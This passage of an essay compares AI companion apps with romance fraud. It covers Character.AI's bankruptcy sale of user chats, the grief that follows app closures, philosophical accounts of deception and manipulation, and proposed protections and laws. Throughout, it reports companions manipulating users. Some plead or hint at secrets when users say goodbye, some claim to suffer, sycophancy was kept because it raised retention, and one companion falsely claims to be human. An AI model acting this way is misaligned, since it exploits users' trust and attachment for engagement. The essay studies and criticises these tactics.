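According to the declaration, active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on Character.AI. The company was looking for a buyer, so it had reason to present its users as devoted. Rijo also points out that the figure may date from before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

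Other companion users seem to spend less time. In an MIT survey of 404 regular users, described in Scientific American, only 15% used a companion every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. These figures are compatible with Character.AI's average if that average counts only the days on which people used the app, or if a minority of very heavy users raises it.

Two hours a day for a year is 730 hours, or about 18 working weeks of 40 hours. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid their participants, this time would be worth £8,760, which is closer to a serious fraud loss than to the price of a subscription. This figure counts every hour as a loss, even those spent on enjoyable conversation. Only the hours that a user wanted to spend on something else are lost, and nobody has measured how many of the 730 those would be.

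In one respect, time fits the pattern of fraud better than money does. Users see the price of a subscription before they buy it, but they give their time a few minutes at a stretch, with no stated total or limit.

Some apps also offer more intimacy to people who spend more time on them. Chen and Hiniker describe Nika AI, an app whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. Scientific American reports that companion apps add random delays before replies, because unpredictable rewards keep people hooked. A fixed delay shortened conversations in Chai's tests, but a variable one could have a different effect.

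### Confidences that change hands

People confide in AI companions as victims confide in fraudsters, and the company usually keeps a record of what they say. Character.AI's bankruptcy raised the question of who would get those records.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell all or most of its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It argued that its 163 million current and past users were not creditors, and planned to inform them through blog posts and links in the app rather than by mail (Rijo, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, 2026).

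In November it chose a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bid for the app. Smirks and Pangs was one day old and did not name its backer. The judge allowed the bid on condition that the company do so, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

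The November contract offered users little protection. It required a court order that would let their chats move to the buyer without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). In the contract, Character.AI gave assurances about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety for the period afterwards.

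On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, in some cases with characters posing as therapists or doctors. The records link each chat to a profile and an IP address. Character.AI's privacy policy had stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

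Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The final terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will run the app and users will keep their characters and chat histories. It also describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but a press statement protects users much less than a binding term would. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

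Among the things a companion takes, intimate data is the closest parallel to the hidden loss in romance fraud. People confided in what felt like a private relationship, the company told them it did not sell their information, and the risk appeared only later. The change of owner also resembles the way workers in scam compounds pass a trusting victim to a senior colleague.

But there is no evidence that Character.AI encouraged people to confide so that it could sell what they said. It is selling because it ran out of money, and the records are useful to a buyer who wants to keep the app going. The chats also don't seem to have been especially valuable in themselves, since at $32 million the buyer is paying less than $3 per monthly user for the brand, the apps, the AI models and the data together. Exposure could still do serious harm to a user who has told a chatbot about an affair or a suicide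 attempt.

### When the companion disappears

Users of companions, like victims of romance fraud, can lose the partner itself, if the company changes it or closes the service.

Replika restricted erotic chat in February 2023, including for people who already had a romantic companion. Scientific American reports that Italy's data protection regulator barred the app the same year, partly because children might be seeing sexual comments. In March, Replika restored erotic chat for people who had joined before February.

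Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down in 2023. A user called Mike said that losing his companion, Anne, felt like "losing the love of my life". He and others had learned a few days earlier that the app was in trouble, which gave them time to say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, posted a request on an online forum and heard from dozens of users, many of whom were grieving deeply. The users all understood that the chatbot was not a person. People who had lost interest in the app were unlikely to answer her request, so these accounts show how painful a closure can be but not how many users it hurt.

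Character.AI users faced the same prospect in October 2026, when the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the app down if it found no suitable buyer. It told users how to export their data and directed anyone who needed support to a list of resources. Subscriptions and billing continued in the meantime.

Changes like these have become a larger part of what people with AI partners discuss. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 about the posters' own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. Over time, the posts moved away from happy intimacy towards technical problems and how companies run their platforms. People probably post more when a companion breaks than when it works, but that would have been true in 2017 too, so it doesn't by itself explain the shift.

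A closure hurts more because of the closeness that came before it, but the company isn't asking the user for anything. The user has no chance to refuse, and the company usually loses a customer. Some withdrawals even protect users at the company's expense. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* notes that Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 to improve their safety. In doing so, the company gave up some of its most engaged users.

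If a company took away a companion that people loved and charged them to get it back, the withdrawal would become a request for money. Charging for features that used to be free comes close to this, and the grief that Frances and Noorily found on a forum for people with AI partners suggests that some users would pay. Replika did not charge extra when it restored erotic chat in 2023, but its users' distress had shown how much they wanted it back.

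## Whether there can be deception when no human is deceiving the user

People can lose money, time or a loved companion without anyone having deceived them. Defenders of AI companions could therefore accept all the evidence about attachment and cost and still reject the comparison with romance fraud. Their argument would run as follows:

- Romance fraud is wrong because someone means to cause false beliefs for gain.
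- Nobody means the user of an AI companion to believe anything false.
- The user knows that the companion is a machine, and chose it.
- So whatever may be wrong with AI companions, it is a different wrong.

This argument is about blame, so it could be right even if companions lead people through the same stages as a fraudster does. Whether it is right depends partly on what counts as deception, which philosophers dispute.

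### Lying, deception and manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is telling another person something you believe is false, with the intention that they believe it. A statement can be a lie even if the other person doesn't believe it. Novelists and actors do not lie, because they do not intend their audience to believe what they say.

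A chatbot with no beliefs of its own cannot lie in this sense when it writes "I missed you". A company can still lie through a chatbot, just as a person can lie to a bank by typing false answers into a cash machine. People also write the advertising, and it is fair to ask what Replika's marketers wanted customers to believe when they called it "the AI companion who cares".

To deceive someone is traditionally defined as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, unlike lying, but it doesn't require a statement. Someone who packs a suitcase so that a watching thief thinks the house will be empty is trying to deceive the thief without saying anything.

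Some philosophers think this is too narrow. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. He seems to have deceived her. Chisholm and Feehan go further and count unintentionally causing a false belief, or letting someone go on holding one, as deception. Many others reply that a person who does this by accident has misled someone but not deceived them.

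Manipulation can work without any false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four aspects of it: whether training rewards a system for influencing people, whether the influence is intended, whether it is covert, and whether it does harm. The paper cites Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It also cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, provided they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do so.

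| | Must the target end up with a false belief? | Must anyone intend something? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | No | Yes, that the listener believe the statement |
| Deception, traditional definition | Yes | Yes, that the target hold the false belief |
| Deception, Chisholm and Feehan | Usually | No |
| Manipulation, Susser and colleagues | No | Yes, to influence the target covertly |
| Manipulation, Baron | No | Yes, to achieve an aim, with recklessness about the means |
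| Functional deception | Yes | No, but the signal must persist because it benefits its sender |

Under definitions that require an intention to deceive or manipulate, a company whose staff never had that intention has done neither, whatever its chatbot writes. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) treats this as a defect. It argues that intention-based definitions cannot readily classify manipulation that emerges from an AI system without anyone planning it, and that such unplanned manipulation may be the larger threat. A defender of those definitions could answer that this influence may be harmful without being manipulation, but calling it something else would not make it more acceptable.

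### Orchids, fireflies and functional deception

Biologists need a definition of deception that does not mention intentions. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female wasps. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen and carries it to the next orchid. The orchid has no mind, so nothing intends the wasp to make this mistake. But the resemblance evolved because, over many generations, the flowers that fooled more wasps left more offspring.

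This is functional deception: a signal causes false beliefs and persists because this benefits its sender, whether or not anyone intends it. (A wasp may not have beliefs in the full sense, but it acts as if the flower were a mate.)

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, discuss a similar case, in which predatory female fireflies copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. They also set out an influential theory by Brian Skyrms. Skyrms measures how much information a signal m carries about a possible state of the world q by how far it changes the probability of q:

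I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q given m) ÷ P(q)]

A signal carries misinformation if it makes something false more probable or something true less probable. Using such a signal is deceptive if its senders systematically benefit and its receivers systematically lose.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that her companion has feelings for her, and a month of messages about how much it misses her raises her estimate to 8%. If it has no feelings for her, and the formula uses her own estimates, the messages have carried log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits of misinformation. They have misled her to some extent even though she still thinks the claim is unlikely to be true. Another user who reads the same messages as a story stays at 2% and receives no misinformation.

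It is less obvious who counts as the sender of a chatbot's replies. The company may gain when a user stays, but the chatbot does not. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive AI systems, treats the system as the sender and defines its deception partly by outcomes that fit its objectives. If the objective is a retention score, the replies that benefit the company also "benefit" the system by this definition.

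The user's loss is also doubtful if she has simply had a pleasant evening. But Artiga and Paternotte argue that a signal is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming, whether or not it benefits the deceiver or harms the target. This account still separates deception from error. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls that distract dominant monkeys and leave more food for the callers. A monkey that mistook a shadow for a predator would mislead the others just as much, but would not be deceiving them.

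Training for retention could give a companion's false statements a deceptive function, much as natural selection did for the orchid's flower. The evidence that it has done so is mixed. The pleas that De Freitas and colleagues found in their farewell audit worked poorly and may come from romantic fiction, in which case they are more like the monkey's mistake than the orchid's flower. Flattery is a better candidate, since OpenAI chose a sycophantic version of ChatGPT partly because more people came back to it. But those people may simply have enjoyed the agreement and not come to believe anything false.

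To establish functional deception, researchers would have to show that a reply keeps users engaged because of what it leads them to believe. They could ask users whether they think a companion can suffer, then randomly vary whether it says it is lonely. If the message increases engagement only among users who think it might be true, false belief is probably the cause, while an equal increase among all users would suggest another cause.

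In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez objects that functional theories, particularly Skyrms's, also count perfectly cooperative exchanges as deceptive, even though nobody exploits anyone. Some companion use may be like this. The companion's warmth gives the user a slightly inaccurate picture of what it is, the user feels better, and the company keeps a customer. *Deception as mimicry* defends a functional theory against other critics by developing an account of mimicry. A chatbot trained on the words of affectionate people is a mimic, but mimicry can be welcome, as when an audience enjoys an impressionist.

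A clear case of functional deception would support the claim that companions and fraudsters work in similar ways, but it would not show that anyone had wronged the user. An orchid can deceive a pollinating insect without being to blame for it. Any blame would have to rest with the people who build and run the companion.

### When an organisation divides the intention

Organised romance fraud often separates the roles that are combined in one person in the objection, who tells the lies, understands them and takes the money. A trafficked worker may copy messages from a script under threat of violence, intending the victim to believe them, while managers keep the proceeds.

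Suppose a worker in a scam compound pastes in messages written in a language he cannot read, so he doesn't know what they will lead the victim to believe. The scriptwriter has never heard of this victim, and the compound's owner looks only at the week's takings. The victim has plainly been defrauded, even though no one person did all of the work of sending the messages, understanding them, aiming them at this victim and collecting the money. A company that makes AI companions therefore cannot clear itself just by showing that no employee lied to a user.

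Someone in the compound did write the script to make strangers believe it, though, and AI companions seem to have no such author. A hypothetical case helps show how much this matters. A program replaces the scriptwriter, trying out random messages and keeping those that bring in payments. After a few months it is sending declarations of love from a soldier who does not exist, which the managers never wrote or requested. If they read the messages, understand why people are paying and leave the program running, most people would still call them fraudsters. If they have never seen a message, it is harder to say whether they are.

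A companion company could be in much the same position, with return visits in place of payments. For example, retention might rise by 4% when a company tests a new version of its companion, entirely because of messages in which the companion says it suffers when the user is away. How much the company is to blame depends on what its staff wanted and knew.

The staff may have released the version with the purpose of making users believe that the companion suffers. If users do come to believe it, the staff have deceived them under every definition above.

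Suppose a manager who did not set out to deceive users reads the companion's messages, sees that they work by making people feel responsible for something that cannot suffer, and keeps them because retention is up. The manager might say that the aim was only retention, and that it would have been just as good if users had stayed for the jokes. But a romance fraudster could say the same, since he wants money and would be equally happy if victims gave it to him without believing anything false. In both cases the false belief is a means to something else. If the manager keeps the messages because they work, and knows that they work by causing a false belief, it is hard to maintain that nobody intends users to believe it.

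Recklessness is less serious than this. The manager is reckless if they suspect that something in the messages keeps people using the companion for a bad reason, and decide not to investigate. That may not be deception on the traditional definition, but it would be manipulation on Baron's.

A company is negligent if nobody there thinks to read the messages when a careful company would have. Its staff have not lied to users or deceived them in the traditional sense, but they could still be responsible for harm they should have foreseen. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when the systems behave unpredictably.

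*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar conclusion by comparing chatbots with novels. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe could not watch people read the book or change the copies they already owned. An AI company can monitor how people use its chatbot and change the chatbot after release, so it has more responsibility for what happens, even though it cannot fully control what the chatbot writes. This argument supports holding companies responsible for foreseeable harm, but it doesn't show that they deceive anyone.

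OpenAI's release of its sycophantic version of ChatGPT looks more like negligence than intent, since the company had no test for sycophancy. Ash's developers, by contrast, checked each new version for sycophancy.

A company can also learn what its product does after releasing it. The companies behind the five apps in the farewell audit may not have intended or noticed the pleading replies, but they have been able to read about them since 2025. Any company that has read about the replies and left them unchanged is now keeping them knowingly.

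Some researchers look for intention in the AI system itself. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses this idea to separate a systematic pattern of manipulation from a chance event. A companion that worked out, before replying, that guilt would keep the user talking would seem to meet this definition, while a reward model that only gives one of four drafts a higher score probably would not. Carroll and colleagues add that calling a behaviour intentional does not excuse the system's designers.

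When Shi and colleagues showed people manipulative replies, some held the company and its developers responsible, some the model and some the users, and many described the responsibility as shared or unclear. The scam compound suggests that a deception need not be less wrong when the work is divided.

### What users know, and what moves them

People who know that a companion is a machine may still wrongly believe that it has feelings, that it is on their side, or that only its character determines what it says. A label that identifies the companion as AI corrects only the belief that it is human. Character.AI goes further and warns users that "everything Characters say is made up", as Voinea and colleagues report. But a user could read that warning every day without learning that a company had kept a particular way of saying goodbye because it made people stay. Similarly, a customer may know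 that a shop assistant is there to sell things without knowing that one brand pays the assistant a commission.

Some companions also say things that contradict the label. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* lists blurring the line between real life and fantasy as one way companions create intimacy. If a user has set up a love scene, "I'm as real as you are" may just be a line in it. If she stops the scene and sincerely asks whether a person is typing, "yes" is a false answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even actors can lie with a line from a play if they intend the audience to take it as a fact about themselves.

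The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that liars invite others to rely on what they say by guaranteeing its truth, and then betray that trust. Whether "I missed you" comes with such a guarantee depends on the setting, and a general-purpose chatbot does not keep settings clearly separate. It may explain a tax form, where the user is entitled to expect the truth, and a minute later say that it has missed her.

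People can be moved by something they know is false. Voinea and colleagues draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who pointed out that people watching a horror film feel something very like fear even though they know they are in no danger. One of their examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who does not believe her chatbot boyfriend is real, but said "the effects that he has on my life are real". A user quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), who had been losing friends, knew they were attached to a fictional character but called it "the one place I can consistently vent".

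Users who know a companion is a machine but still react to it emotionally are not being deceived, any more than people who cry at a film are. But the companion could influence them without changing what they believe. Someone might stay up for another hour because a plea upsets her, even though all her beliefs about the software that produced it are true. The companion could therefore be manipulating her without deceiving her.

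When a companion pleads with a user to stay, she can see what it is asking but not why the company lets it ask. The plea is therefore partly hidden, even though someone who thinks manipulation has to be covert might call it open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that it can be a poor test in some cases.

### Agreed fiction

Many philosophers think that people who talk to AI companions are taking part in a story. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. Children playing doctor can use a cup as a stethoscope without being deceived, and if a companion's "I love you" is part of a similar game, it doesn't deceive the user either.

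This is a serious reply to the charge of deceit, and it fits what many users say. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who compared her chatbot to romance novels, which people enjoy while knowing they are not true. The reply is also fairer to users than assuming that anyone who loves a chatbot must be confused. Many everyday untruths deceive no one. If a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both know this means she does not want to see him, the servant is not lying. A companion's "I missed you" could likewise be a conventional way of saying "welcome back".

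The reply is most convincing when the user wrote the character. Ayrin customised ChatGPT to play her boyfriend, Leo, and asked for someone dominant, possessive and protective. If Leo sulks when she goes out, ChatGPT is following her instructions, so she has little reason to say that his jealousy deceived her. She did not write everything, however. ChatGPT added two other lovers to the story, building on a fantasy she had described.

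A user who writes a character also has no say in how the system chooses the character's lines. Suppose an app drafts four replies that all suit a possessive boyfriend, and sends the one most likely to keep the user talking. Although she asked for the possessiveness, she did not ask for somebody else to steer the story towards longer sessions, and nothing in the story would reveal the steering.

Not all fictionalists think make-believe is harmless. Mallory holds that people can learn about the world from chatbots, so they can presumably pick up errors too. Tom Roberts, a philosopher whose work Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* describes, warns that a likeable fictional character that discusses the day's news may persuade people of falsehoods. Voinea and colleagues think companies are responsible partly because they design chatbots in ways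 that blur fiction and reality.

Roberts also argues that make-believe explains why people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off. That is probably true of most users, but it fits poorly with those who grieved when Replika changed or Soulmate closed. For them, the relationship may have stopped working like a story, even though they could still have correctly called it one.

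*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) concludes that fictionalism helps explain how people relate to chatbots but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns. One reason is that users spend real money and time on the story and reveal real secrets. If children playing shop used their own savings, someone could still be taking advantage of them even though it was a game.

### Trust, reliance and consent

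Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's goodwill, and so it can be betrayed. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine and not on his goodwill.

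A victim of romance fraud trusts the offender in this sense and is betrayed. A user can rely on a companion to answer at three in the morning, but if it has no goodwill, it cannot betray her. She may still trust it by mistake, because everything it writes sounds like goodwill. She may also trust the company, whose people can let her down. A user might confide in a Character.AI chatbot because the company said in its policy that it did not sell personal information. If she then read about the auction, she might reasonably feel betrayed by the company rather than by the character.

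Baier also proposes a test for whether trust is morally sound. Roughly, trust is unsound to the extent that one side relies on a trait in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Suppose a companion remembers birthdays because users like it. The company could tell them so, and they would still like it. Now suppose the companion hints at a secret whenever someone tries to leave, because curious people find it hard to go. The hint works less well once people perceive an intent to manipulate them, so a company that uses it relies partly on users not seeing what it is doing, and fails Baier's test.

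The test also helps show what users have consented to. By choosing a companion, people agree to what they have been told about it and to what they could reasonably expect. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who each misstate the highest price they would pay or the lowest they would accept. Each knows the other does this, so neither is guaranteeing the truth and neither is lying. But they have agreed only to a tactic that both know about. If one had secretly read the other's notes, he could not defend himself by saying they had both agreed to bluff.

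Users could consent to much more than they do now if companies told them more. Some people in the study by Shi and colleagues recognised a manipulative reply and accepted or even preferred it, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. An adult who wants a clingy companion, and knows that its clinginess also serves the company, has given real consent. A company could find out how many of its users are like this by telling a random half how it selects replies and seeing how many switch to a version that selects them differently. Since people often skip notices, it would also have to check that users understood.

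People's reasons for choosing an AI companion complicate their consent but don't invalidate it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier research in which the main reasons were a lack of social support, including loneliness, and dissatisfaction with human relationships. People also wanted interaction that felt low-stakes, emotionally safe and easy to control. A lonely person can still choose a companion freely. But someone with few alternatives is less able to walk away from a tactic they dislike, so their choice is weaker evidence that they accept everything about the companion.

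Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, discuss Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", meaning subtle, everyday influence that people hardly notice and partly participate in. They suggest adding some friction to chatbot conversations and giving users tools for intervening. This approach treats users as neither dupes nor fully informed partners. That is probably realistic about how most people use companions, since someone can usually go along with an illusion and still sometimes want to know what is behind it.

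### Users who do not regard themselves as victims

Comparing AI companions with romance fraud risks insulting people who are happy with their companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 23% of its discussions concerned therapeutic or transformative uses, and members credited their companions with healing and personal change. One wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." People who join such a community are probably more enthusiastic than most users, and feeling better doesn't prove that the companion was the cause. But they are adults describing their own lives, and a critic who calls them victims is claiming to understand their relationships better than they do.

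In many cases that claim would be wrong. Suppose a woman pays a posted monthly price for a romance she knows is fictional, sees her friends as often as before, and would not mind learning how the company selects the replies. Nobody has wronged her, and strangers who find the relationship sad have no evidence that it harms her.

Her contentment does not settle whether the company has treated other users well. Some victims of romance fraud also valued the relationship, and the offender had still wronged them. One can criticise a tactic without blaming the people it works on or calling them foolish or helpless. In the farewell experiments, much of the extra conversation came from people who were trying to leave politely, and a company that profits from such politeness deserves criticism.

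### How much of the objection survives

The objection refutes the claim that AI companions are inherently fraudulent. A companion deceives nobody if it is openly artificial, presents its affection as fiction, and makes its price clear to the user, however attached the user becomes. Attachment also does not show that anyone has manipulated the user.

The premise that nobody means users to believe anything false is weaker, because it depends on what a particular company's staff intend at a particular time. It may be true when a model first produces a manipulative reply and false a month later, after someone has worked out why the reply works and decided to keep it. The premise that users know what they have chosen is only partly true, since they usually know they are talking to a machine but often don't know what tactics it uses to keep them engaged.

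Even a company that knowingly keeps such replies usually deceives people about less than a fraudster does. A victim of romance fraud is wrong about whether the partner exists, whether there is an emergency and where the money goes. Someone using an AI companion may be wrong only about whether the companion suffers when she is away, or why it asked her to stay. Learning the truth would normally end the fraud victim's relationship, though some victims still feel attached. Many companion users would probably be annoyed but carry on if they learned how the company chose the companion's replies.

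## Which protections against fraud would work for AI companions

Learning the truth gives a victim of romance fraud a strong reason to stop paying, so much of fraud prevention means telling victims the truth before they send money. Users of AI companions already know their partner is software. But other protections rely on things like a suspicious stranger, an unusual payment or a friend who notices something is wrong.

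### Warnings, delays and refunds

The UK's Online Fraud Charter of 2023 is a voluntary agreement between the government and technology companies. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, it asks platforms to warn users about direct messages from unknown accounts that may be fraudulent, to offer fast ways to report fraud, and to remove fraudulent accounts quickly. Meta's Messenger, for example, warns users when a chat with a new contact matches common scam patterns.

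Romance fraud warnings depend on people picking out a dangerous stranger from many harmless ones. Someone who downloads a companion app has chosen the companion, so there is no stranger to screen out. The timing of the warnings is still worth copying. Before the first conversation, an app could tell new users which features cost extra, what would happen to their chats if the company were sold, and whether the app selects replies by how long they keep people talking.

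Payment delays rely on a bank noticing an unusual transfer. UK banks can hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours longer than normal, which gives the victim time to think away from the offender's pressure. A $15 subscription would not trigger such a delay. Delays are somewhat better suited to apps that sell unlimited tokens or virtual gifts, which could make users wait a day before an unusually large purchase.

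Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund most victims who lose money to fraud through domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to catch fraud early. Refunding an AI companion's subscription fees would return little money and could not give users back their time. But making companies pay for the harm their companions cause could give them a similar incentive to look for it.

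### Reminders that the companion is AI

Karpas reports that legislators in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years, and that most of these bills rely on disclosure rather than limits on design. Michal Luria, one of the researchers Karpas interviewed, thinks this approach is based on a misunderstanding of users. She says nearly all of them realise they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it does not change how their brains respond.

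Experiments partly support her. Kleinert and colleagues found that people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, but closeness still grew as they talked. In *CompanionSim*, people who rated simulated conversations liked a chatbot less when it mentioned being an AI, and had less confidence in its competence and reliability (cognitive trust). Their emotional trust in it (affective trust) did not fall significantly. Reminders might therefore make people more careful about a companion's advice without making them less attached, although these raters had no bond with the chatbots.

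Reminders that a chatbot is not human could also do harm, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises their argument in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people confide in chatbots precisely because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder that their one source of support is not human may also make isolated people feel lonelier. In the worst case, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn, a reminder could encourage a user to think of suicide as a way of joining the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality.

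Their point about loneliness is plausible, but the paper reports no trial of reminders. The argument about confiding is weaker, because users who already know the companion is a machine may learn nothing from being told again. One message cannot establish that a reminder caused a death, or how often reminders might do so. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to hold them back, such as during an emotionally intense conversation.

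Some of that research may be possible in New York, where the law has required reminders for all users since November 2025. Companies could compare how users' behavior changed there with how it changed over the same period in states without such a rule. The comparison would not work if a company sent the same reminders to users in every state.

The content of a reminder may matter more than its frequency. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025) would have required a notice that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which addresses a belief some users may really hold. A notice could also explain why a companion tends to mention a secret when people try to leave. That tactic works less well on people who think it is meant to manipulate them, so there is better evidence for this kind of notice than for another reminder that the companion is not human.

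### Help from other people

A friend can help a fraud victim by spotting the lie and by offering company after the relationship ends. The second kind of help also applies to people leaving an AI companion. The trials described earlier, one in which students texted each other and one in which regular users gave up ChatGPT, suggest that human contact can reduce loneliness, but neither tested whether it helps people who want to leave a companion.

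How friends react probably matters too. Most of the fraud victims Whitty interviewed had dismissed a warning from someone close to them, and some later felt too ashamed to ask for help. Someone whose friends call their AI partner pathetic may well stop mentioning it and keep using it. Inviting them out and asking how the companion affects their sleep, work and friendships would probably help more.

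Peer support could reduce the shame, particularly if it came from people who had used companions heavily. Online communities for people with AI partners already offer sympathy when an app changes or closes. But their members mostly value these relationships, so someone who wanted to quit might need a different group.

### Changing the product

Some protections shift the work of preventing harm from users to companies. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* gives the example of the dating app Bumble, which automatically detects and blurs nude images so that recipients can decide whether to see them. A company that makes AI companions is better placed to protect users than Bumble is, because it controls the system that produces the messages.

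The easiest protections to start with are rules for how a companion responds when a user says goodbye. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions not express jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when a user leaves. A rule that covered only these emotions would still let a companion hint that it has one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest in the farewell experiments. De Freitas suggested to Karpas that regulators might define which tactics are acceptable when users cannot perceive them.

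A simpler rule would require a companion to answer a clear goodbye with a goodbye, without adding a question, request or new subject. The rule would need an exception for users who may be about to harm themselves, because their goodbye could be a suicide note. Companies could check compliance cheaply by repeating the farewell audit on each new version.

Replacing retention with a measure of benefit would be harder. Kirk and colleagues point out that growing attachment is not necessarily worrying, since in healthy human relationships the early excitement also fades while attachment deepens and brings benefits. A company would therefore need to measure the benefits separately, for example by asking users about their mood, sleep and friendships after three months. A survey of only current users would miss people who had left because the companion was making them miserable, so the company could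 choose a random group at sign-up and follow all of them, including those who quit.

Even then, an average could hide harm to a small number of heavy users, so the company would have to examine those users separately. It could still use quick measures to find promising versions and use the slower survey only to block harmful ones. Ash's developers used their sycophancy checks in a similar way.

Leaving should also be easy. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend clear ways to delete a companion's memories, reset the relationship, set boundaries or leave without emotional pressure. Subscriptions should be easy to cancel too, and the Federal Trade Commission's order against Match Group requires the company to make cancellation simpler. A grace period would let people undo a deletion they regretted, as long as the companion did not send them pleas during it.

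### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that apply to AI companions, but only the EU's law restricts manipulation in general terms. California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). New York's duties are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, and its penalties are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement*. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required that people be told they are dealing with an AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

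| | California SB 243 | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is AI | Known minors, and anyone else if a reasonable person would be misled | All users, at the start (at most once a day) | All users, unless it is obvious |
| Repeated reminders | Every three hours, known minors only | Every three hours, all users | None |
| Suicide and self-harm protocol | Yes | Yes | No specific rule |
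| Ban on manipulation | No | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| Who can act | Injured users | Attorney general | National authorities |
| Possible cost to the company | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law may therefore cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use for company. But most adults know they are talking to a chatbot, so a company may never have to give them a notice telling them so.

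An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted law does not include this requirement, which would have applied directly to engagement optimisation. The earlier version also required reminders for everyone.

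Only users in the longest conversations will see New York's three-hour reminder. The average active user of Character.AI spends about two hours a day on it, so they would see the opening notice but not the reminder.

Legislators have continued to propose stricter rules. In August 2026, a California Assembly committee approved SB 300, which includes measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

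### Whether the EU ban needs intent

The EU's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. An AI system breaks it only if the system meets four conditions together:

- A company has put it on the market or into service, or someone is using it.
- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
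- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

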